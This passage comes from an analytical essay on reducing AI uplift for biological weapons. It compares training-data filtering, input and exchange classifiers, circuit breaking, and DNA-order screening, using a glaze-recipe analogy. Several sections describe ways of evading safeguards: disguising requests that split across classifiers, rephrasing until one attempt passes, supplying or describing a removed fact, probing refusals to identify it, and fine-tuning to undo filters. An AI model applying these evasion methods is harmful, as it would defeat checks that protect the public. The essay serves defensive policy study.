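Critics attacked both decisions. Opponents of withholding the details pointed out that many scientists had already heard the results, and that other virologists might work out the rest. On the other side, Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the outcome it did. Others thought the government should have reviewed the experiments before they began, because a result is much harder to withhold once it exists.

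A training-data filter avoids some of these problems. It leaves the journals unchanged, so health officials can still read the papers, and the developer doesn't have to decide who deserves a copy. But this criterion gives the developer little reason to filter a dangerous result that a journal has already published openly, so anyone who thinks models should not explain such papers needs a different argument.

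### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The hardest link to find may be one that no document contains, such as how the kiln should look when it is time to stop. A filter can't remove such a link, so the developer has to choose among the links that are in the data but hard to find.

Removing a written link can still help when the chain also requires an unwritten skill. Suppose 1,000 outsiders try to copy a glaze, have everything except the firing schedule, and 10% of them can learn to judge the kiln. If a model gives them the schedule 95% of the time, about 95 succeed. If the schedule is filtered out and they have to search for it, with a 10% chance of finding it, about 10 succeed. Needing the unwritten skill lowers both numbers by the same factor, so the filter prevents the same proportion of successes as it would without that requirement.

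A model might also help people acquire a skill it has never read about. For example, it could look at a potter's photograph of her kiln, suggest firing the glaze for longer, and adjust its advice after seeing the result. She would still need many firings, but would waste fewer.

Unwritten knowledge may still be published in other forms. A video of a guild member at work could show what the text leaves out, and a filter for text documents would not remove it. Researchers also disagree about how much protection the need for such knowledge provides. Chan and colleagues describe limited practical skill as a significant barrier for non-experts, but they also cite an analysis according to which the barrier is overstated.

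### A trial against the open internet

The most direct evidence on how models compare with search in practical work comes from a randomised laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together served as a proxy for a virology workflow. They received safety training and the goal of each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

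The researchers gave 76 people the ordinary internet, including search engines, textbooks, videos and read-only access to forums. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked their questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

The main test was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant, including the largest (69% against 55%).

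The models did seem to help people get further. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In one task, that group also succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight harm to a large benefit.

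These results fit the view that a model adds little where the methods are public, but they don't test it directly, because the trial did not compare easy-to-find facts with hard-to-find ones. Almost everybody also failed the main test, for reasons that may have had little to do with missing information. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. One task that people traditionally learn from a mentor was much easier than the researchers had expected, perhaps because videos had shown participants some of what a mentor would have.

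The trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups at the success rates it found. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The participants were novices, who may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers checked, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture. Somebody with more training might have got much more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, for this reason and because models have improved since mid-2025. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

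### Search that reads everything

To create a group that had only the internet, the researchers had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. Few people outside a trial now search without those summaries, so the baseline for "hard to find" is changing.

A search agent makes the link even easier to find. This is a program that uses a language model to run many searches, open the results and follow up on what it finds. It can read 2,000 results, including pages in languages its user doesn't know, where a person may give up after 20. The two forum posts about the firing schedule are then no longer hard to find, even if the link was removed from the training data of the agent's model.

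A search agent can't read a paid archive without a subscription or recover a deleted page that nobody copied. If search agents keep improving, links found only in such places are the safest to remove under this criterion. Removing scattered or foreign-language links will probably become less useful first.

### Checking what is hard to find

The obvious way to establish that a link is hard to find is to look for it. This is harmless for a glaze, but for a weapon the searchers would be trying to assemble the dangerous procedure. Their notes would show which parts are public, where they are and which part is missing, and could be more useful to an attacker than the model.

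Export control has an easier version of this problem. Companies gather the catalogues and photographs because they want to sell their products, and a list of foreign suppliers is not usually dangerous. Companies should not compete to prove that a hazardous fact is available. A developer could leave the search to government specialists with security clearances, as Anthropic relied on the NNSA's expertise for its nuclear classifier. The developer could also start with its own records of licences, languages and dates, which give some indication of availability without a search for the link.

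A failed search also proves less than a successful one. Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that the firing schedule is findable, and would find it 80% of the time if it were. After the team fails, there is still about a 17% chance that somebody else could find it. Results are harder to judge when experts do the searching, because they know the right search terms and may find in five minutes what a beginner could not find at all. The developer has to decide whether it is worried about experts or beginners.

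### Help with facts that anyone can find

The comparison with search can also miss much of what a model does. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Part of that gain may have come from the models applying public facts correctly. Removing a hard-to-find fact would not affect that ability unless the task needed the fact.

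The model saves time even when it only repeats public facts. Batalis notes that chatbots may appeal especially to non-experts because they seem easy to use. People who would have given up may therefore keep going.

A modest increase in the number of capable people could greatly raise the risk of an epidemic. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing one might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the necessary laboratory work and helped them plan. The estimate is very uncertain. It depends on how many people could succeed, regardless of whether the help they got was public.

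Suppose 1,000 people want to copy the glaze, and finding the three public links by search takes 200 hours. If half of those still searching give up every 100 hours, 250 people start looking for the firing schedule, and 25 find it. With a model that lacks only the schedule, all 1,000 start looking for it, and 100 find it. An unfiltered model would have let 950 people succeed, so the filter prevents 850 successes, but four times as many people succeed as with search alone.

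## The case for removing the link that is easiest to catch when a user supplies it

A potter who has found the missing link can type it into the prompt, whichever link the developer removed. The developer can't stop her from finding it, but can check what she types if the model is hosted. This view therefore favours removing a link that reveals her purpose when she supplies it. An unfiltered model might reveal the additive in answer to a vague question about glazes. If the additive has been filtered out of the training data, she has to mention it herself, and an input classifier can check for it.

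Removing the link that is easiest to catch can mean removing one that is easier to find. Suppose 30% of the people who want to copy the glaze can find the additive by searching, and the classifier catches 95% of prompts that mention it. Only 10% can find the firing schedule, but it looks like any other list of temperatures, so the classifier catches just 20% of prompts that contain it.

| Link removed | Can find it | Get past the classifier with it | Complete the chain |
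|---|---|---|---|
| The additive | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| The firing schedule | 10% | 80% | 8% |

If the developer considered only how hard each link is to find, it would remove the firing schedule, and more than five times as many people would succeed.

### What a user can put back

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, explain why removing knowledge from a model is not enough. They imagine a model trained on a few facts about animals: a cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big, striped cat; and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who doesn't want the model to discuss tigers removes everything about them, but keeps "big" and "striped" because they also describe zebras. A user can then describe a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again.

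No unlearning method can remove knowledge of tigers more thoroughly than leaving tigers out of the training data, and a model trained without them has the same weakness, so the argument applies equally to data filtering. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to check a model's inputs and outputs.

Their paper only argues the case, but O'Brien and colleagues tested it on their filtered models. They had a language model write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 biology abstracts, aiming for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Models saw only the question in the "closed-book" version of the test. In the "open-book" version, they also saw the abstract, and both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

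The abstract contained the answer, so the test was closer to reading comprehension than to completing a chain, whereas the potter needs the model to combine the additive with three other links. Still, the filtered models could use the passage even though they had lost much of a whole subject. A model that has lost only one link retains more of the context, so it should be able to use a supplied fact at least as easily.

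O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which makes a model worse at processing dangerous text even when a user supplies it. The developer trains a finished model further on both harmless and dangerous text. The training keeps the model's internal activity on harmless text close to what it was, but pushes its activity on dangerous text in an unrelated direction, so the model can no longer use the information that activity carried. The team added small sets of trainable parameters at six layers to do this.

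Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving the right answers in the open-book test, even when given the abstract. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, and no model the team tested withstood fine-tuning on dangerous text combined with the open-book test. Circuit breaking is therefore better suited to hosted models that users can't fine-tune.

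Circuit breaking may also be hard to apply to one link. The researchers had a large collection of biology papers to train on, while the guild's developer has 30 documents about the additive. If it did work, the model would be just as unhelpful to a guild member who mentioned the additive for a good reason. An input classifier lets the developer decide what to do after an alarm.

### Screening DNA orders

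Biosecurity has a well-developed version of the same idea. Researchers routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how responsible suppliers, including his own company, check these orders. They compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

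*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA "the highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain". Its authors and their research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene. They chose it partly because almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires it, and partly because only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, most of them in a few countries.

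Their remaining reason, the closest to the argument about links, is that a DNA order contains the sequence itself, whereas a supplier can learn almost nothing about a buyer's plans from an order for pipettes. Pipettes are just as necessary for laboratory work, but checking who buys them would mostly identify laboratories. Similarly, every copy of the guild's glaze needs a kiln, but a classifier that looked for kilns would flag every potter.

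IFP estimates that roughly 80% of suppliers need to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. The estimate draws on a model of someone trying to buy dangerous DNA. The buyer may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again, unless the police step in. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% does almost nothing in this model, because the buyer can easily find one that doesn't. The benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50–60%. According to a footnote, 80% is a target rather than a threshold.

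The target is also based on the assumption that screening deters buyers as well as blocking orders. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random still succeeds 28% of the time. The 72% chance that the supplier will stop the order, and may report him, should discourage him from trying. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of the suppliers that screen.

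The model is available only on request, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the benefit comes from its assumptions about deterrence. The authors also work at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field.

Checks on language models have the same coverage problem as checks by suppliers, because a potter can ask another company's model. A check on a single hosted model therefore does little unless the other models are much worse at the rest of the recipe.

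### Gaps in the screening, and the new US rules

For years, suppliers in the United States screened orders voluntarily, an arrangement Gammack calls "largely an honor system". A supplier that skips the checks saves money and may win the customers that careful suppliers turn away. In a 2026 open letter, reported in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking Congress to require screening.

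On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy that makes part of the voluntary system mandatory. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested.

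The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and may be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone, and a later administration could change the policy.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US requirements could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

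Mandatory screening would still have gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports reservations about the new policy that several biosecurity experts shared with *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders too short for the rules to cover and buyers who split an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

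IFP acknowledges several of these gaps and wants suppliers to share information so that they can recognise an order split among them. It also names other places that need controls. Synthetic DNA is therefore a chokepoint in a looser sense, not a step that every practical route must pass through.

### How an input classifier works

An input classifier scores each prompt and compares the score to a threshold, much as a training-data filter does with documents. The classifier can be a language model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests.

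*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked prompts and answers with separate classifiers. Testers got past them by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked dangerous alone. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then, as the model writes its answer, checks that answer in the context of the prompt.

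To measure how well the systems worked, the researchers had people look for a way of prompting that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked for more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Test queries | Serious vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 |
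| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 |

At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding only two could easily be luck. The two-stage result makes an improvement more likely, though the researchers had changed the questions and the rewards for testers by then.

In the two-stage system, a lightweight classifier screens all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one, which makes the decision. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the main model's internal activity as it processes the text, so it needs almost no extra computing. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) estimates that the probe needs about a million times less computing than a separate language model would.

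Cunningham and colleagues' final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier published version. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, these figures are close to false-alarm rates. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got all eight answers in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts working outside the reward programme had found such a method against the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

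Google DeepMind also uses probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They sent only the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. When setting the threshold, they treated false alarms on ordinary requests as the most serious errors. They also report that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the classifier.

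A detection rate is therefore of little use unless we know which users it applies to. A classifier that catches 95% of careless users may catch far fewer of those who have practised evading it.

### A thousand alarms for each real one

Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

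Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, in line with Anthropic's figure, means about one alarm in 500 is real. Raising detection from 95% to 100% barely changes that share, because harmless requests far outnumber the dangerous one. A second check helps more. If it confirms 95% of the real alarms and clears 95% of the false ones, about 50 false alarms remain per million requests, and roughly one alarm in 56 is real.

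None of this matters much if the service only refuses to answer, because a refusal rate of 0.1% is a small nuisance and the dangerous user is still refused 95% of the time. But she can rephrase the request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, she has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

To prevent this, the service has to act against the account as well as the prompt, for example by closing the account or sending it to a human reviewer. Closing accounts at the first alarm would shut out about a thousand innocent users for each dangerous one. If the service handled 100 million requests a day, its reviewers would have to read 100,000 alarms a day. The service could wait for several alarms from one account, but a potter who asks about glazes every day may set off several innocently.

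### What makes a link distinctive

Choosing the right link can improve these odds, because the classifier only has to recognise a particular fact instead of judging whether a request is dangerous. A rare name helps the classifier find mentions of that fact. The share of its alarms that are real depends on how often people mention the fact for harmless reasons.

Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day. Ten of them come from people who are copying the glaze and have to supply the missing link. The classifier flags every request that contains the link.

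| Link removed | Innocent requests that mention it | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| The additive | 40 | 20% |
| The mineral | 1,000 | 1% |
| The purification | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| The firing schedule | 20,000 | 0.05% |

With the additive, a reviewer reads 50 requests a day and finds ten copiers, whereas with the firing schedule she would have to read about 2,000 requests to find one.

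The developer can estimate the number of innocent mentions from its own logs, and should do so before training. The number of training documents that mention the substance is only a rough guide, because people may write little about a substance they often ask about. Counting the classifier's alarms instead of exact mentions would also be sensible, because if the additive's name is also a surname, the classifier has to distinguish the two from context.

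Classifiers have difficulty with context. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyberattacks partly because dangerous prompts in that field look very similar to common requests from people defending their systems. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests probes on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic, describes probes in its subtitle as "Risk Detectors, Not Context Adjudicators". This weakness matters less for a link with few innocent uses, because the topic alone is then good evidence of what the user wants.

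The user may also paste in a long document that mentions the additive in only one sentence. If a probe averages its score over 5,000 tokens and only ten concern the additive, those ten have little effect on the result. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and designed a version that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. This should work well for a distinctive link, because a single clear mention is enough to trigger the probe.

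### When the user doesn't mention the link

If the potter already knows what the additive is, she can ask the model only about the mineral, the purification and the firing schedule, then stir in the additive without mentioning it. The model has given her the other three links, and the classifier has received only ordinary questions about pottery.

If half the people who find either link can use it without mentioning it, the additive goes from the better choice to the worse one:

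| Link removed | Complete the chain if everyone has to mention it | Complete it if half don't |
|---|---|---|
| The additive | 1.5% | 16% |
| The firing schedule | 8% | 9% |

The two links are about equally good to remove when a quarter of people can avoid disclosing the link that is easiest to catch. If more people can, the developer should go back to removing the link that fewer people can find.

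Whether she can avoid mentioning the additive depends on how it affects the other steps. If it changes the glaze's melting temperature, the model can't give her the right firing schedule without knowing what she has added and how much. She also has a reason to mention it when a batch fails and she wants to know why. Under this criterion, a good link to remove should therefore affect the rest of the recipe as well as have a rare name. An additive she can stir in at the end is a poor choice even if its name is distinctive.

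DNA screening doesn't have this problem, because a buyer can't get the DNA without telling the supplier what to make. For the same reason, it doesn't depend on what is in a language model's training data. If a shop that sold the additive checked its customers, it would catch the potter whether she learned about the additive from a model, a book or a friend. Removing the additive from the model's training data would not improve the shop's check.

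A user can also describe a link without naming it, which is a reason not to rely on the name alone. An exchange classifier may still catch this, because the model has to interpret the description in order to help, and its answer may make clear which link the user means.

Shumailov and colleagues warn that when a model refuses to give a chemical recipe, a malicious user may learn which recipes are worth pursuing. This risk is greater when the developer removes a single link, because an outsider could name one glaze ingredient after another until the service refused. The service could instead answer vaguely and flag the account for review, or refuse questions about several harmless additives as well. Refusing more questions would better hide which ingredient is hazardous, but would produce more false alarms.

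None of this helps with an open-weight model, because users can switch the classifier off. Circuit breaking is a poor substitute, since they can fine-tune the model to undo it. A developer that plans to release a model's weights later should not choose a link on the assumption that it can always check requests.

### Giving the link to people the service trusts

A hosted service can still tell trusted users about the additive by setting up the separate database that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A museum conservator restoring one of the guild's bowls would then get an answer that includes the additive, while other users would get an answer from a model trained without information about it.

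For a single link, this database could be as small as the 30 documents the filter removed. The provider could correct it without retraining the model, log each use and withdraw access from anyone who misuses it. Removing a fact the model has already learned is much harder.

Trusted access would also reduce false alarms. If 36 of the 40 innocent requests that mention the additive each day come from people the service has already checked, the service can exclude those requests from its alarms. The ten copiers would then account for ten of the remaining 14 alarms, raising their share from 20% to 71%.

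Checking people may cost less than it used to. IFP cites a study in which an AI-assisted check of a DNA customer cost $1.18, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate. The report proposes a credential that researchers could obtain once and use with both DNA suppliers and AI services. Such a system could also reveal suspicious activity that no single company would notice. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on it.

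The provider would still have to decide whom to trust, a difficulty that also arose in the dispute over the bird flu papers. Companies that sell DNA check customers' publications, institutional affiliations and similar credentials, but an amateur potter with a good reason to ask may have neither publications nor an affiliation. A trusted user can also pass the answer on or lose control of the account. Someone else could then enter the additive into another model, where the provider can't see the prompt.

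## The case for removing the whole subject

The guild's developer can only compare links it knows about. Potters in other countries may make the glaze in ways that nobody at the guild has heard of, and those ways could still work after a cut that breaks every listed route. The developer could instead remove the whole subject that probably contains the routes, which here means everything about glazes and kilns.

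Suppose there are six unlisted routes. A cut chosen for the listed routes has a 50% chance of breaking each unlisted one. Removing the whole subject has a 98% chance, because a route would have to avoid pottery almost entirely to survive. If the chances are independent, the cut has a less than 2% chance of breaking all six, and removing the subject has an 89% chance. Real routes overlap, so the difference is probably smaller, but it grows with every route the developer has missed.

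A broad filter also removes most of the adjacent facts, including the survey of colouring materials and the kiln manual, so the model has much less from which to infer the additive. A user who already knows the additive also gains less, because the model can't provide instructions for using it.

A filter for the whole subject is also easier to build. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 example documents, while the guild's developer has 30 on the additive. A broad filter is meant to remove text about other glazes, so flagging that text isn't a mistake, as it would be for a classifier aimed at the additive. The developer can therefore lower the threshold and miss fewer documents.

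### Broad domains and simple tendencies

The studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed suggest that filtering whole scientific domains can create more durable safeguards than filtering simpler tendencies, such as toxicity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) interprets the early evidence the same way.

This supports removing a whole subject less than it first appears to, because a tendency differs from a fact. A model can be abusive using ordinary words it has read in harmless text, but it can't name the additive unless it has read or inferred the name. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the pattern arises because filtering can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not tendencies that don't require such knowledge. If they are right, a single link should be about as easy to suppress as a subject, provided the filter finds the text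 and the model can't infer the link.

### A model with little biothreat knowledge

*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, is the most thorough public test of removing a whole subject from training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material.

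One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, filtering removed about 5–9% of the documents, depending on the training phase and the filter's strength. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, and the whole two-stage filter took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they made two stricter versions. In the first, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately instead of showing the options together. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models with circuit breaking on the first version, and no better than chance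 on the second.

Tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology showed no overall loss. The researchers then trained the models on about 300 million more tokens of biothreat-related text to see how quickly they would learn the filtered-out knowledge. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, had usually failed within a few hundred. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that this gap measures how much the missing knowledge protects a model, because the gap could shrink or reverse when they changed the conditions of the comparison.

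Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands at little extra cost, and O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 is a lot. They expect collecting good text to be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But collecting text is an obstacle only if the filter has removed a lot, because a user who wants to restore one missing link needs just one good description of it.

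The models were weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests covered only multiple-choice knowledge. More importantly, no model in the experiment lacked just one link, so the results show that removing a whole subject can work, but not that it works better than removing part of one.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues filtered a wider range of text, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and got a smaller effect. They compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 but would have cost too much to run on all the training text, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94.

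They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples each. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about harmful subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would get 25%, so filtering removed a third of the accuracy above chance. Scores for general knowledge, prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. The results for mathematics were too noisy to show much.

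Two-thirds of the measurable knowledge remained after filtering, despite the classifier's high F1 score on artificial documents. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine percentage points above guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the same filter would affect a model with strong knowledge of the subject.

Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They think success may depend on details of the filter.

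### Removing medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of their medical filters by how much compute it would take to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text as well as the filtered one did. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30.

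Both effects grew with model size, starting from 61 million parameters. Token filtering probably works better than document filtering because it also catches medical phrases inside documents about other things. It also does less damage to other knowledge, since token-filtered models were better at biology than document-filtered models with the same level of medical knowledge.

The difference between 7,000 and 30 exaggerates the practical advantage, though. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either method scored close to chance. The advantage was clearer when the models wrote their own answers to health questions. One filtered model, for example, described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

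The experiments also suggest why a developer might choose to remove too much. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and training a larger model. This works because an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves some of the rest, and a larger model can learn more from what is left. But aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

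A model that knows nothing about a subject can still answer questions about it badly, so the developer may want to teach it to refuse them. When models were trained to refuse health questions, those with medical tokens removed from their training data refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. Models with entire medical documents removed from their training data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

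Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. These models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar. But if only one link is removed, everything around it is still familiar, so the model may be more likely to fill the gap with a confident guess than to refuse.

### Models of proteins and DNA

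Developers of biological models also filter by subject. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, roughly as a text model learns from words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that directly compare a broad filter with narrower ones. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on the filtered data.

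Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%. The broad filter removed 42 times as many entries, but in models with 650 million parameters it increased error on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much. Performance on other proteins barely changed with either filter, so the extra removal brought a moderate benefit with almost no measured harm. The broad filter's advantage grew with model size.

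Filtering also limited how much the models' predictions of the effects of viral mutations improved with size. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as unfiltered models on these predictions, but 99% as much on predictions for other proteins.

One result favours narrower filters. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, so they had not generalised from the remaining families to the missing ones. This helps a developer who has a complete list of what is dangerous, because filtering weakens the model on those families and little else. But it would give no protection against dangerous families the developer left off the list.

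None of these filters lasted once the researchers trained the models on the missing data. Restoring the lost performance took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model, though the cost rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so it is much easier to collect than text about biothreats.

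Wei, Siegel and Henderson report similar problems in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. They studied Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA whose developers had filtered viruses that infect humans out of its training data. The model regained some of the missing ability after very little further training. Filtering also hadn't removed all of the ability in the first place, since the model's internal activity still carried information about the effects of viral mutations. Wei and his co-authors caution that Evo 2 predicts these effects too unreliably for anyone to misuse it easily. Its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect.

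Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wei and others, apparently the one behind this analysis, for their conclusion that filters for niche scientific topics don't last. If so, the main evidence against narrow filters comes from a model of DNA and a filter that covered a whole class of viruses, which is far broader than a single link. Related viruses also share parts of their sequences, so a model can learn about one from another, whereas text about the mineral doesn't contain pieces of the additive's name.

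### When the gap gives the answer away

Suppose an outsider has a list of 200 substances that could be the guild's additive, and she asks the model what each one does in a glaze. If the developer removed only the text about the real additive, the model can describe the other 199, so she can identify the additive by elimination. Removing everything about glazes prevents this, because the model can't describe what any of the substances do in a glaze and she can't narrow the list.

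In a 2011 paper on information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of risk an attention hazard. Drawing attention to an idea or fact can make harm more likely even when it is already known. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of possibilities to search, and a hint about which ones are promising saves a lot of work. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, since anyone who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

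The outsider learns less from one gap if the model has many others. If the model couldn't have described 20 of the other substances anyway, the outsider is left with 21 candidates. A rare link is therefore easier to hide than a common one. If the purification appears in 6,000 documents and the model can't describe it, the omission is conspicuous. The outsider could also put the same questions to another company's model and look for substances that only one of the two can describe, which would rule out most of the gaps that nobody created deliberately.

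The developer's own records create a similar risk. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents they had filtered out. If the guild's filter leaked, it would reveal the secret if it targeted the single link, but only a long list of words about pottery if it covered the whole subject.

A developer could try to disguise a small gap by filling it with false information. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar, though their aim was to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. They had a language model rewrite biothreat documents to include errors, then added the rewritten documents to the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge, perhaps because they taught the models enough about the subject to guess well. Removing a few dozen harmless links along with the important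 one might disguise the gap better, and would be a step towards removing the whole subject.

Removing a whole subject does reveal that the developer considers it dangerous. That matters little for biological weapons, because people already know that developers worry about them. It would matter more for a subject that few people had recognised as dangerous.

### Losing help with medicine and defence

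Most people who ask about a dangerous subject have good reasons. A filter for biothreats removes text that doctors use to recognise infections and that vaccine researchers use to plan their work. In cybersecurity, somebody repairing a program needs to know how an attacker would break into it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to beneficial ones.

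In an extreme case from the unlearning experiments on Harry Potter facts, one model lost all its nearby knowledge when Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove every supporting fact. Filtering before training seems to do much less damage. Rathi and Radford found only a slight loss in biology, which is closely related to the medicine they had removed, and none in other subjects.

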